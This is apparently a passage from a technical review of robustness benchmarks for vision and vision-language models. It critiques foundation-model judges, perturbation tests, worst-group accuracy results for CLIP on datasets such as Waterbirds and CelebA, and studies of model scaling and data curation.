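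They then recruited 364 people online. Two people looked at each image and either named its class or marked it as invalid, meaning it did not belong to the task. The table gives the percentage of misclassified images that people accepted as valid and still showing the intended class, calculated from the counts for the larger of two step sizes.

| Task | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
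| Handwritten digits | 36 | 44 | 14 |
| House numbers | 12 | 18 | 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 7 | 43 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 64 | 27 | 53 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 60 | 44 | 86 |

In 11 of the 15 combinations, fewer than half of the apparent failures were real. With the GAN on CIFAR-10, only 5 of 69 were. These figures somewhat understate the share of real failures, because images count against the generator when the two people disagreed about their validity. Some of the counts are also small (the autoencoder produced only 14 teddy bears). The FMR search has an advantage over the GAN and the diffusion model because it starts from real photographs, and its judges remove at least some of the bad images. Its error rate may therefore be much lower, but the table shows how many bad images the judges have to remove.

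The best generator depends on the task. The diffusion model did well on photographs and badly on digits. Even within ImageNet, its images still matched their labels far more often for pizzas than for teddy bears. Checking labels on a few classes is therefore weak evidence about the others, as the primates also showed.

Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps made images less valid or changed their labels more often. Small steps are therefore not a general safeguard, although they prevented the mass rejection of primate images.

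### Embeddings that move under ordinary edits

A model used as a judge should also produce the same output when an edit doesn't change an image's content. Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested this in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (2026), using four CLIP image encoders and two versions of DINOv2, a Meta model that learns from images without text. They applied nine common edits, including JPEG compression, brightness changes and several kinds of blur.

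For each image x and edit P, they computed the embeddings f of versions at five evenly spaced settings k and found the smallest ball that contains them all. Its radius is

r = min_c max_k ‖ f(P(x, k)) − c ‖

where c is the centre of the ball. The radius is 0 if the edit never changes the embedding, and it cannot exceed 1, because all embeddings have length 1.

Liu and colleagues conclude that the six models are "generally non-robust", but they set no threshold for the term. On ImageNet, a large CLIP model (ViT-L/14) had an average radius of 0.084 under JPEG compression and 0.108 under defocus blur. Two points in a ball of radius 0.108 are at most 0.216 apart, so vectors of length 1 in that ball have a cosine similarity of at least 0.977. Vectors this close can still get different zero-shot labels, because the labels can depend on much smaller differences. In the invented example of the cat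 photograph, the similarities for "cat" and "dog" differed by 0.03.

The same CLIP model's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet fell from 68.4% to 65.1% under JPEG compression and to 59.0% under glass blur. On photographs of food, simulated frost lowered it from 92.0% to 79.3%. A linear probe on the largest DINOv2 model lost at most 4.4 points on ImageNet and 9.1 on food. The accuracies on edited images are averages over several strengths of each edit, with no search for the worst case.

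Larger models aren't always more stable judges. When images were edited, the embeddings of larger CLIP models moved more than those of smaller ones in almost every comparison, while the larger DINOv2 model was more stable than the smaller one. Liu and colleagues reduced the movement in CLIP by fine-tuning it on 20,000 images. They trained it to give a compressed copy the same embedding as the original. They also trained it to keep its old embeddings for unedited images, so zero-shot accuracy on those images hardly changed.

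Accuracy also fell roughly in a straight line as the radius grew. An evaluator could use the radius to flag images on which the judge is unreliable. People would have to label those images, because deleting them would make the test easier and bring back the primate problem.

### A gap that selection creates

Even a judge that never approves a wrong label would distort the comparison between itself and the tested model. Let J mean that the judge labels an altered image correctly, and M that the tested model does. Leaving the search aside, perturbed accuracy is

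PA = P(M | J) = P(M and J) / P(J)

while the judge's own accuracy on the same images is P(J | J) = 1. Suppose two equally good models are each right on 80% of altered images, independently of each other. Whichever one acts as the judge scores 100%, and the other scores 80%. The search widens the gap further, because it targets only the tested model's errors.

The score also depends on which mistakes the two models share. If the judge is right on 80% of images and the tested model on 60%, independent mistakes give a perturbed accuracy of 60%. If the tested model is right only on images that the judge also gets right, perturbed accuracy rises to 75%, even though the model is still right on 60% of all images. A model that judged itself would score 100% on the images it approved.

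Zhang and colleagues partly accept this. They interpret a small drop in accuracy as a sign that a model's predictions resemble those of the foundation models, and they warn that a model made to agree more closely with the foundation models may inherit their weaknesses and social biases. For specialised fields such as medical imaging, where general models can be weak, they suggest adding judges trained for those fields.

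Rankings of tested models are more informative than the gap, because the same judges are used for every model. The rankings can still favour a model trained on data similar to CLIP's. To measure this effect, an evaluator could repeat the ranking with an unrelated judge, or have people label a sample of both approved and rejected images.

### Comparing scores from different images

Zhang and colleagues argue that FMR is reliable even though each model normally gets its own images, because FMR and perturbed accuracy were strongly correlated across CIFAR-10 networks tested on one shared set. But FMR is perturbed accuracy divided by standard accuracy, which ranged only from about 91% to 95% across these networks. The division therefore multiplied every score by between about 1.05 and 1.10, so the two measures could hardly diverge. The networks were also all tested on the same images, so the result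 can't show that scores from different images are comparable.

The adversarially trained network provides a more useful comparison. The table gives each network's FMR on both sets of images, with perturbed accuracy in brackets (all in percent).

| Images generated against | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 57.79 (55.1) | 95.96 (82.2) |
| Adversarially trained network | 62.41 (59.5) | 66.18 (56.7) |

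The two networks differ by less than 2 points in perturbed accuracy when each is tested on the images generated against it. Over both sets of images together, the adversarially trained network averages 69.5% and the ordinary one 57.3%, a difference of 12 points. But the ordinary network gets slightly more right than the adversarially trained one on the images generated against the latter.

Testing a network on the images generated for it measures how easily this particular search can fool it, but doesn't show which network copes better with a given set of altered images. Testing every network on the images generated for the others would show this without generating new ones. It would also show when a high score comes only from images aimed at a different network.

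FMR also varies between experiments that look the same. An ordinary ResNet-18 with 95.38% standard accuracy on CIFAR-10 has an FMR of 51.69% in the main results, 54.17% in the comparison of architectures, and between 57.79% and 57.82% in four other experiments. On nine-class ImageNet, a ResNet-18's FMR is 26.97% in one place and 23.94% in another. Zhang and colleagues don't explain these differences or give error bars, so gaps of a few points between their experiments are weak evidence.

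### The variance argument

Zhang and colleagues also defend their judges with a theorem. They argue that every test is biased, and that bias towards a collection of foundation models is better than bias towards one fixed dataset because the collection's estimates vary less.

The theorem treats a dataset as an attempt to estimate the mean μ of the true distribution of images. Dataset i gives the estimate μ + εᵢ, where the error εᵢ comes from how people collected the data. The errors follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension. A conventional model learns from one dataset, so its estimate has variance 1. A foundation model learns from m datasets of sizes n₁ to n_m and in effect averages them by size. Its variance is

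Var = Σᵢ nᵢ² / (Σᵢ nᵢ)² ≤ 1

With ten datasets of equal size, the variance is 0.1. Much of the advantage disappears if one dataset dominates. If one supplies 90% of the images and the other nine share the rest equally, the variance is 0.81.

The formula has no terms for pairs of datasets, because the proof drops them on the ground that each error has mean 0. That is not enough, since the errors must also be uncorrelated. If every pair has correlation ρ, the variance for m equal sources is

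Var = 1/m + (1 − 1/m) ρ

For ten sources whose errors have a pairwise correlation of 0.5, the variance of the average error is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55 times that of a single source. Adding more sources can never bring this ratio below 0.5. Web datasets are likely to have correlated errors because they often draw on the same sites.

The assumption that errors average to zero is harder to defend. If all the sources contain too few pictures of primates, pooling them preserves the shortage, so the estimate varies less but is no more accurate. Zhang and colleagues attribute the primate case to a shared bias of this kind.

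The theorem also covers the covariance Σ, which describes how images vary around the mean, but this part of the proof contains a mistake. It evaluates the same expression as Σ² for the single dataset and as Σ for the pool. With Σ² in both places, the proof shows only that the pool is no worse than the single dataset.

More fundamentally, the theorem does not cover labels. A model could estimate the average image perfectly and still label an altered image of a monkey as a dog. The theorem also does not show that models are better than datasets, since a benchmark assembled from ten independent sources would gain just as much.

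### CNS-Bench: checking the filter against people

Comparing a judge's decisions with human labels makes it more trustworthy. Dünkel and colleagues did this for CNS-Bench, a fixed set of 192,168 images generated by a diffusion model. The images cover 100 ImageNet classes and 14 shifts: eight styles, such as cartoon or tattoo, and six weather conditions, such as snow or fog.

Each shift comes in graded strengths. For every combination of class and shift, the team trained a small set of extra weights θ_shift, which they add to the diffusion model's weights θ:

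θ* = θ + s · θ_shift

The scale s runs from 0 to 2.5 in steps of 0.5. The extra weights switch on only after the first quarter of the generation process, when the picture's layout is in place. A bucket can therefore gather more and more snow while otherwise staying roughly the same.

Strong shifts sometimes destroy the object in an image, so Dünkel and colleagues needed a filter to remove such images. Earlier benchmarks had used CLIP to compare each image with its class name. Dünkel and colleagues run four checks and remove an image if it fails two. Two checks compare the image with text, one naming the class and the other naming both the class and the shift. The other two compare the image with its unshifted original, one using CLIP and the other DINOv2. The filter uses no ImageNet-trained models because those are the models being tested.

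To validate the filter, they generated snowy and cartoon-style images, automatically set aside the easy cases, and had 14 graduate students label about 2,700 hard ones, two students per image.

| Filter | Bad images removed | Good images wrongly removed |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP and class name | 90% | 36% |
| Four checks | 88% | 12% |

The CLIP filter removed more than a third of the good images, especially hard ones, so a ResNet-50 seemed to lose less accuracy than it did on the human-labelled set. This is the same problem as in the primate example, here measured against human labels. With the four checks, the loss was close to the one on the human-labelled set.

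In a separate check of 300 images from the finished benchmark, people found three that no longer showed their class. The 1% error rate is reassuring, although with a sample this small, the true rate could be as high as about 3%. The detailed labels also cover only two of the 14 shifts.

On paintings, a plain vision transformer did better than the other architectures at low shift strength and worse at high strength, so a test at a single strength could have supported either ranking. In cartoon style, many failures appeared abruptly at a scale of 1.5, perhaps because classifiers began to predict "comic book", which is an ImageNet class.

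Large CLIP and DINOv2 models lost only 5 to 7 points at the strongest level, while a ResNet-50 lost 18. They may be that robust, but the filter also uses CLIP and DINOv2, so it may favour models that recognise the same images. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that biases from CLIP's training data remain in the benchmark.

Evidence that the generated images are realistic is mixed. Fine-tuning a ResNet-50 on a mixture of these images and ImageNet raised its accuracy on the real renditions of ImageNet-R from 27.3% to 37.6%, so the synthetic styles have something in common with real ones. But a classifier that kept about 95% accuracy on generated snow, rain and fog up to a scale of 1.5 reached only 62% to 70% on real photographs of such weather. Dünkel and colleagues attribute this gap in part to other differences in the photographs, such as low image quality and partly hidden objects.

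### Paired evaluation and real photographs

Generated images are less risky when they are used only to choose which real tests to run. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) develop this use by pairing each model's answers on the clean and altered versions of an image.

A pair of answers can turn out in five ways. The model is right both times, goes from right to wrong, goes from wrong to right, repeats the same wrong answer, or replaces one wrong answer with another. The drop in accuracy is the share of images that went from right to wrong minus the share that went from wrong to right, so it doesn't determine either share. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, anywhere between 10% and 30% of images may have gone from right to wrong.

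FMR has the same limitation. A ResNet-50 with 76.26% standard accuracy and 30.59% perturbed accuracy has an FMR of 40.11%, but if both accuracies come from the same images, the share of originally correct answers that it kept could be anywhere from 9% to 40%. The share is probably near the top of that range, since the search is designed to produce errors and not corrections, but the paired answers would show the exact share.

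Pairing also shows changes in confidence. Many systems accept an answer only above some confidence threshold, so a drop in confidence can make the system reject an answer that is still correct. Wei and colleagues prove that, when the separate lists of answers are available, adding the number of images in each class that the model got right both times gives the tightest possible limits on how often this happens. The full five-way count narrows those limits no further. It can, however, narrow the limits on a more dangerous change, from an accepted correct answer to an accepted wrong one, and did so in 195 of the 450 cases they examined.

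The real tests used photographs of ImageNet pictures shown on a screen or printed on paper. The labels come from the original pictures, so no model has to judge them, but people have not yet checked whether the objects are still recognisable. Taking these photographs is slow, so it is useful to predict which pictures will cause failures.

Wei and colleagues applied nine digital corruptions to each picture at two strengths, and averaged the probability that a classifier gave to the true class over the 18 altered versions. They selected the 20% of correctly classified pictures with the lowest averages. The table shows what share of all failures under mild photographic conditions this selection contained, averaged over 44 classifiers. A random selection would contain 20%.

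| Pictures selected by | Screen photographs | Print photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under corruption | 67% | 45% |
| Probability under 18 milder changes, such as shifts in brightness | 60% | 37% |
| Confidence on the clean picture | 58% | 36% |

The scores contain information about individual pictures, not just their class. Swapping the scores among pictures of the same class lowered the chance that a failed picture ranked as riskier than one that did not fail from about 85% to 55% for screens, and from 80% to 58% for prints, where 50% is guessing. Mistakes in the synthetic images only make testing somewhat less efficient, because failures are determined using the real photographs. The method helps little under the harshest print conditions, where the ranking was barely better than guessing and so many pictures failed that the order of testing hardly mattered.

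## Worst-group accuracy and why zero-shot models fail some groups

Effective robustness and FMR are calculated from averages, so neither shows which kind of image a model fails on. Worst-group accuracy does, but it requires a test set where every image has both a class label and a group label.

### Defining the worst group

Let P be the distribution of all labelled images (x, y), and P_g the distribution within group g. For a classifier f and a loss ℓ, Zhang and Ré define average error and worst-group error as

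E_avg(f) = mean of ℓ( f(x), y ) over P

E_wg(f) = max over g of [ mean of ℓ( f(x), y ) over P_g ]

If ℓ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, E_wg(f) and E_avg(f) are the worst-group and average error rates. The robustness gap is E_wg(f) − E_avg(f), which equals average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy.

A small gap between average and worst-group accuracy can mean that a model does badly everywhere. On the WILDS satellite images, zero-shot CLIP with a ResNet-50 image encoder has an average accuracy of 13.2% and a worst-region accuracy of 10.5%. The gap is only 2.7 points, but a model with accuracy this low is not robust.

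Much of this work goes back to *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the Waterbirds dataset. The dataset consists of photographed birds placed on new backgrounds, with each image labelled "waterbird" or "landbird". Each combination of bird type and background is a group. Of the 4,795 training images, only 56 show a waterbird on land.

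They also used CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits. The task is to tell whether the person has blond hair, and the attribute is gender. Blond men are the smallest group, with 1,387 of the 162,770 training images.

A ResNet-50 trained by ERM reached 97.3% average accuracy on Waterbirds but 60.0% on the worst group. On CelebA, the figures were 94.8% and 41.1%. Both networks classified at least 99.9% of the training images in every group correctly, but they generalized poorly to new examples from the worst groups.

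The remedy that Sagawa and colleagues studied is group distributionally robust optimization, or group DRO. It replaces the average loss in ERM with the loss of the worst group:

min_θ max_g [ mean of ℓ( f_θ(x), y ) over the training images of group g ]

Group DRO alone changed little, because a network that fits every training image has almost no loss in any group. Adding a strong penalty on large weights stopped the network from fitting every training image, and worst-group accuracy rose to 84.6% on Waterbirds and 86.7% on CelebA, compared with 21.3% and 37.8% for ERM with the same penalty. However, group DRO needs a group label for every training image, and in this form it retrains the whole network.

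### Three sources of group shift

Zhang and Ré sort their benchmarks by what distinguishes the groups within a class.

- **Spurious attribute.** The groups differ in an attribute that has a spurious correlation with the class, such as the background in Waterbirds or gender in CelebA.
- **Subclass.** The groups are narrower categories within the class. BREEDS Living-17 has 17 broad classes of living things built from ImageNet, and its class "ape", for example, includes gibbons and gorillas.
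- **Data source.** The groups have the same label but come from different collections. CIFAR-10.02 merges CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.2, a separately collected dataset with the same ten classes. The class "airplane" therefore has one group from each.

The meaning of a low worst-group score depends on the dataset. In CIFAR-10.02, each of the 20 groups combines one of ten classes with one of two sources, and the worst group may belong to a class that is hard in both sources. Isolating the effect of an attribute such as source requires comparing groups of the same class.

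*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) reports an OpenAI CLIP model's accuracy on Waterbirds by bird type and background. The model recognised 88.3% of waterbirds on water but only 70.1% of those on land. For landbirds, accuracy was 99.1% on land and 90.5% on water. The mismatched background lowered accuracy in both classes, by about twice as much for waterbirds.

### The zero-shot audit

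Zhang and Ré used 11 foundation models and nine benchmarks to test whether zero-shot models avoid the problem that Sagawa and colleagues found. Nine of the models classify images and are versions of either CLIP or CLOOB, a similar model with a modified contrastive loss. The other two are GPT-Neo language models, which they tested on two benchmarks of written comments and reviews.

The table shows worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in percent, for a small and a large version of CLIP. "Group prompts" are prompts that also describe the group.

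| Model and prompts | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 | CIFAR-10.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, class names | 36.6 / 92.2 | 74.0 / 81.9 | 6.0 / 86.7 | 39.1 / 69.9 |
| ResNet-50, group prompts | 55.9 / 87.8 | 70.8 / 82.6 | 30.0 / 90.6 | – |
| ViT-L/14, class names | 25.7 / 87.3 | 62.1 / 71.9 | 4.0 / 86.6 | 72.0 / 93.2 |
| ViT-L/14, group prompts | 27.4 / 85.5 | 72.4 / 81.8 | 48.0 / 96.6 | – |

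The ResNet-50's gap ranges from 7.9 points on CelebA to 80.7 on Living-17. (The 6.0% is attributed to CelebA in the paper's introduction but appears under Living-17 in its results tables.) Across all the models, Zhang and Ré found clear gaps on seven of the nine benchmarks, all except the satellite images and a set of product reviews.

On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was between 24.1% and 47.0% for all seven image models with reported figures. With two classes, random guessing would give 50%. These models are therefore systematically wrong about the worst group, as one would expect if the background often affects their predictions more than the bird does.

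The larger CLIP model did much better on CIFAR-10.02 but had lower worst-group accuracy than the ResNet-50 on the other three benchmarks. These are only two models, but the results suggest that increasing model size does not reliably improve worst-group accuracy.

### How much depends on the prompt

Zhang and Ré made group prompts by writing the attribute or subclass into the text, as in "a waterbird on a land background". This is impossible for CIFAR-10.02 because no phrase describes which collection a picture came from.

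The largest gains were on Living-17, where the ViT-L/14's worst-group accuracy rose from 4.0% to 48.0%. The image embeddings were the same with both sets of prompts, which means much of the original failure came from the text. The embedding of a broad class name can be far from some of the animals it covers, and naming the animals fixes part of that. All the zero-shot worst-group scores on Living-17 are multiples of 2%, which is consistent with ImageNet's 50 test images per category, so a score of 6.0% would be three correct answers out of 50.

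Group prompts had mixed results on datasets with spurious attributes. On Waterbirds, they raised worst-group accuracy by 19 points for the ResNet-50 and by less than 2 for the ViT-L/14. On CelebA, they helped the larger model and slightly hurt the smaller one. Even the plain prompts had an advantage, since Zhang and Ré tried several templates and kept the one with the best worst-group accuracy on validation images.

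Worst-group figures also vary a lot between experiments that look alike. An appendix table in the same paper lists the ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds as 49.8% instead of 36.6%. *Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) reports 59.4% for a large CLIP vision transformer, and Zhang and Ré report 25.7%, although both used prompts that contain little more than "this is a picture of a waterbird". Different pretrained weights may explain the gap. At 34 points, it is larger than most improvements that papers in this field report, so comparisons are safest within one paper.

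### Zero-shot models against trained ones

Setlur and colleagues tested whether zero-shot classification is more robust to spurious correlations than ERM on labelled data, using Waterbirds, CelebA and two text benchmarks, CivilComments and MNLI. In CivilComments, the task is to classify comments as toxic or not, and the spurious attribute is whether a comment mentions religion, race or gender. In MNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the spurious attribute is whether negation words are present. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent.

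| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 59.4 | 77.7 | 59.3 | 76.5 |
| ERM | 70.7 | 54.8 | 61.4 | 67.3 |
| Zero-shot, predicting the attribute | 90.6 | 95.0 | 86.7 | 92.4 |

In Setlur and colleagues' comparison, ERM beats zero-shot classification on Waterbirds and narrowly on CivilComments, while zero-shot classification wins by 23 points on CelebA and 9 on MNLI. They describe their CelebA task as predicting gender, with hair colour as the attribute, which reverses the usual setup. These results are more mixed than their conclusion that zero-shot models do no better than ERM models, but they do support the claim that zero-shot classification does not reliably protect against poor worst-group accuracy.

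More surprisingly, the last row shows that the same models that fail on waterbirds over land can tell land from water in at least 90% of the images of every group. Setlur and colleagues tried to use this by putting the attribute into the prompt. Asking for the label and the attribute together lowered worst-group accuracy on three of the four tasks. Telling the model to ignore the attribute raised worst-group accuracy by 9 points on CelebA, lowered it by 6 on CivilComments, and raised it slightly on the other two.

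### Why contrastive pretraining favours the background

Their explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of a network to rely on whichever useful feature is easiest to learn. They analyze it in a simple model of contrastive pretraining. The label y is 1 or −1, and the attribute c equals y with probability p. An image contains a robust feature x_r, which is y plus random noise of size σ_r, and a background feature x_c, which equals c exactly. It also contains noise unrelated to either. Each caption describes the label or the attribute, never both.

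With φ for the image encoder and ω for the text encoder, both linear, pretraining minimizes

−2 · mean[ φ(x)·ω(t) ] + mean[ ( φ(x)·ω(t′) )² ]

where t is the image's own caption and t′ is a caption drawn independently. The first term rewards agreement between true pairs, and the second penalizes strong similarity between arbitrary ones.

If p is close to 1, the captions "waterbird" and "water" accompany nearly the same images. The text encoder that minimizes this loss gives them the same embedding, so a zero-shot classifier can't score an image for "waterbird" separately from "water". The image encoder puts more weight on the background than on the robust feature, because only the robust feature is noisy.

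Suppose, with invented numbers, that the classifier gives the background twice the weight of the bird, so it answers "waterbird" whenever x_r + 2x_c is positive. Let σ_r be 1 and p be 0.95. For a waterbird on land, x_c is −1, so the classifier is right only if x_r exceeds 2, which happens for about 16% of such images. For a waterbird on water, it is right 99.9% of the time. Its average accuracy is about 96%. A classifier that used only x_r would be right 84% of the time in every group.

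Setlur and colleagues prove that in their theoretical model the zero-shot classifier does worse than guessing on the worst group, while a zero-shot classifier of the background makes few errors in any group. The proof assumes unlimited training pairs, so collecting more of the same data would not help. It also assumes that the spurious correlation is as strong in pretraining as in the task and that the background carries no noise. Nobody knows how closely web captions meet these conditions. The prediction that worst-group accuracy falls below chance fits the CLIP models in Zhang and Ré's audit, but not the 59.4% that Setlur and colleagues measured.

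Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) reached a similar conclusion and tested it by fine-tuning models. For *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, they made a dataset of nine object classes in which 80% of each class's training images had a background of one particular colour, then changed the colours at test time. CLIP models fine-tuned with the contrastive loss were no more robust than models fine-tuned as ordinary classifiers, even when the captions named both the object and the colour. The contrastive loss itself therefore appears to offer no protection against shortcuts.

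### Using the model to find the groups

A model that recognises backgrounds better than birds can still be used to label the backgrounds. Setlur and colleagues use this ability in their method, Prompting for Robustness. A person describes the suspected attribute in words, and the foundation model predicts it for every labelled training image. Each combination of class and predicted attribute becomes a group. Group DRO then trains a linear classifier on frozen features, using these predicted groups in place of human group labels.

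Worst-group accuracy rose to 91.1% on Waterbirds, 88.1% on CelebA, 77.8% on CivilComments and 81.3% on MNLI. Group DRO with the true groups scored less than 3 points higher on each. The bound on the method's worst-group error has one term for the error of ordinary group DRO and another for the foundation model's mistakes about the attribute, so the method should work best where the foundation model can easily identify the attribute.

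They also applied the method to data without public group labels. Patients with a collapsed lung often have a chest drain, and a classifier can learn to spot the drain instead of the disease. GPT-4V marked drains in 2,400 chest X-rays, and an ERM classifier had 76.1% average accuracy and 51.8% worst-group accuracy on the resulting groups. Their method raised worst-group accuracy to 68.6%. It still requires someone to suspect that the classifier relies on the drain, and it is no longer zero-shot because it needs labelled examples of the task.

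### Conflicting evidence on scale

Setlur and colleagues also compared models of different sizes, using language models from 70 million to 12 billion parameters on the text benchmarks and three sizes of CLIP on Waterbirds. As models grew, the robustness gap stayed the same or widened, while the gap for predicting the attribute shrank. But when they trained a linear classifier with group DRO on the frozen image embeddings, larger models had higher worst-group accuracy. The larger models' embeddings therefore contain more of the needed information, which is the premise for training small adapters on them.

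Wang and colleagues found a more favourable trend with model size. Their dataset, CounterAnimal, divides photographs of 45 kinds of animal into an easy group with a common background and a hard group with a rarer one. One CLIP model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% of those on grass. Among models trained on LAION-2B, a dataset of two billion image-text pairs, average accuracy was 20.0 percentage points lower on the hard groups than on the easy ones for a medium-sized vision transformer, and 10.6 points lower for the largest model.

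Part of that improvement comes from measuring the drop in percentage points, since the larger model is also more accurate on the easy photographs (87.6% against 73.2%). In logits, the drop shrinks only from 0.88 to 0.75. Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold for effective robustness, so some benefit of size probably remains, but it is much smaller than a halving of the drop.

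Filtering the pretraining data reduced the drop, but adding more data did not reliably reduce it. The ViT-L/14's drop was 16.0 points with LAION-2B and 9.4 with DataComp-1B, a filtered set about half as large.

CounterAnimal may measure more than reliance on backgrounds. Wang and colleagues chose the groups by looking for backgrounds on which one CLIP model did badly, and such a search will also pick up other things that make images hard to classify. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) attributes the accuracy gaps between groups mainly to differences in viewpoint and size and to confusion between similar species. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that focusing the classifier on the object itself hardly changed the gaps for two strong CLIP models, which were about 10 and 6 points.

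### A study of 194 models

The broadest evidence on scale comes from *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, July 2026), which tested 194 public image-text models without further training. The models range from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters and cover 16 families and 24 training datasets.

Besides ImageNet and CelebA, Sarridis and colleagues used UrbanCars, which has two spurious attributes. Each image is a composite of a car, a background and a second object, such as a traffic light or a cow. The classifier must tell urban cars from country cars, and each of the three elements can be urban or rural, which gives eight groups. To keep the background out of the prompts, they described the classes by car type, using terms such as "sedan" for urban cars and "pickup" for country cars.

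They measured association with Spearman's correlation, which compares rankings. It is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

| Correlation with | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

ImageNet accuracy also poorly predicts performance on UrbanCars, with a correlation of 0.27. Two models with 83.1% and 83.0% accuracy on ImageNet scored 86.4% and 31.2%, respectively, on the worst UrbanCars group. The first model also scored 89.2% on the worst CelebA group, so zero-shot classification can succeed on these benchmarks, but it is hard to know in advance which models will do so.

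Models with more parameters tended to be more accurate, mainly when the context helped. The correlation between parameter count and accuracy was 0.52 on images whose background and extra object both matched the car, and 0.16 on images where both conflicted with it. Training dataset size correlated with accuracy about equally in the two cases (0.53 and 0.54). Sarridis and colleagues suggest that larger models get better at exploiting context, which is useless or harmful when the context is misleading.

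### Comparing models that differ only in size

Large models often have better training data too, so a plain correlation can't isolate the effect of size. Sarridis and colleagues picked 11 sets of models with the same family, training data, image resolution and patch size but different numbers of parameters. Within each set they compared every smaller model with every larger one, which gave 26 comparisons. On average, the larger model scored 2.6 points higher on ImageNet but 0.6 points lower on the worst CelebA group and 4.2 points lower on the worst UrbanCars group.

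On UrbanCars, the average loss from using a larger model is concentrated in comparisons involving SigLIP and SigLIP 2 models trained on WebLI, Google's private dataset. In those nine comparisons the larger model lost 15 points on average, while in the other 17 it gained about 1.5. Across all 26, it did better in 12, worse in 13 and the same in one. Size seems to hurt in this line of models and to make little difference elsewhere.

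Individual scores also vary erratically. In one set of SigLIP 2 models, the score went from 82.4% to 34.4% to 50.4% as model size increased. Nearly all the UrbanCars scores are multiples of 0.8%, which fits a group of 125 test images. With a group that size, chance alone would move a score by about 4 or 5 points, too little to explain a 48-point drop. One possible cause is a bias toward one of the two sets of prompts. If a model's embedding of "pickup" lies slightly closer to all the images, the model will call too many cars country cars, and accuracy on some urban group will fall sharply whether or not the model relies on backgrounds.

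The choice of prompts affects the result. When Sarridis and colleagues repeated the test with 80 templates, the correlation between parameter count and accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group rose from 0.05 to 0.19, and the correlation for dataset size rose from 0.41 to 0.49. The relation with model size is still weak, but it would be too strong to say there is none.

### The 25-point gap and curation

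Sarridis and colleagues conclude that the quality of training data matters as well as its size. Their main evidence is that, on UrbanCars, models trained on the curated dataset DFNDR-2B had an average worst-group accuracy of 78.7%, while models trained on CommonCrawl-2.5B, which they class as unfiltered, averaged 54.1%. They attribute the gap to curation alone, which is hard to accept given other rows of their results.

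| Training data | Selection, as Sarridis and colleagues describe it | CelebA worst group (%) | UrbanCars worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFNDR-2B | filtered and reinforced | 78.0 | 78.7 |
| DFN-2B | filtered | 73.3 | 62.8 |
| CommonCrawl-2.5B | unfiltered | 77.7 | 54.1 |
| MetaCLIP2-2.5B | curated | 84.2 | 49.7 |
| DataComp-1B | filtered | 81.1 | 62.0 |
| CommonPool-1B | unfiltered | 52.7 | 62.0 |

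DFN-2B is also a filtered dataset of about two billion pairs, and it accounts for only 9 of the 25 points. The other 16 points are the gap between DFN-2B and DFNDR-2B, which adds "reinforcement", extra training signals from other models. The last two rows are the closest to a controlled comparison, since DataComp-1B is a filtered version of the CommonPool data at the same scale. Filtering coincides with a gain of 28 points on CelebA and no gain on UrbanCars.

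The role of dataset size needs a similar qualification. Models trained on 13 million, 128 million, 1 billion and 12.8 billion unfiltered CommonPool pairs averaged 21.2%, 40.7%, 62.0% and 60.8% accuracy on the worst UrbanCars group. Nearly all the improvement comes by 1 billion pairs, and the models trained on the least data reach only 3.8% accuracy on ImageNet. At least part of the correlation of 0.41 may therefore reflect the difference between weak models and competent ones. The correlation provides little evidence about the effect of going from two billion pairs to ten.

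Correlations across public models can't show which of these factors causes robustness. Each laboratory changes its data, training recipe, image resolution and architecture together, and models from the same laboratory are not independent observations. The matched sets hold several of these factors fixed, but they cover only five training datasets. Finding the cause would require training models that differ in only one respect, as Fang and colleagues did to test the effect of captions and Mayilvahanan and colleagues did to test the effect of drawings.

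## Contrastive adapters: improving the worst group from frozen embeddings

A user who can't retrain CLIP on better data can still train a small model on its embeddings. The usual choices are a linear probe and an adapter, both trained by ERM on the task's labelled images. Zhang and Ré tested both on embeddings from CLIP's ResNet-50. The table gives worst-group accuracy followed by average accuracy, in percent.

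| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Living-17 | CIFAR-10.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 36.6 / 92.2 | 74.0 / 81.9 | 6.0 / 86.7 | 39.1 / 69.9 |
| Linear probe | 7.9 / 93.5 | 11.9 / 94.7 | 53.3 / 90.8 | 51.3 / 77.7 |
| Plain adapter | 60.8 / 96.0 | 36.1 / 94.2 | 70.7 / 94.0 | 68.8 / 86.0 |

Training raised average accuracy every time, but it lowered worst-group accuracy in some cases and raised it in others. On CelebA, the linear probe lowered worst-group accuracy from 74.0% to 11.9%, and the adapter lowered it to 36.1%. On Living-17, the same kind of adapter raised it from 6.0% to 70.7%.

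### How training loses a rare group

The groups of Living-17 are nearly equal in size, with between 1,009 and 1,076 training images each, so neglecting one of them substantially raises the average training loss, which ERM minimizes. In CelebA, the class "blond" contains 22,880 women and 1,387 men. Those men are 0.85% of all training images, so classifying every man as "not blond" raises the average loss only slightly.

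Unequal group sizes are only part of the explanation. In CIFAR-10.02 the largest group has more than nine times as many images as the smallest, yet both methods helped. This is probably because the collection a picture came from is a poor guide to its class, whereas a celebrity's gender is quite useful for predicting hair colour.

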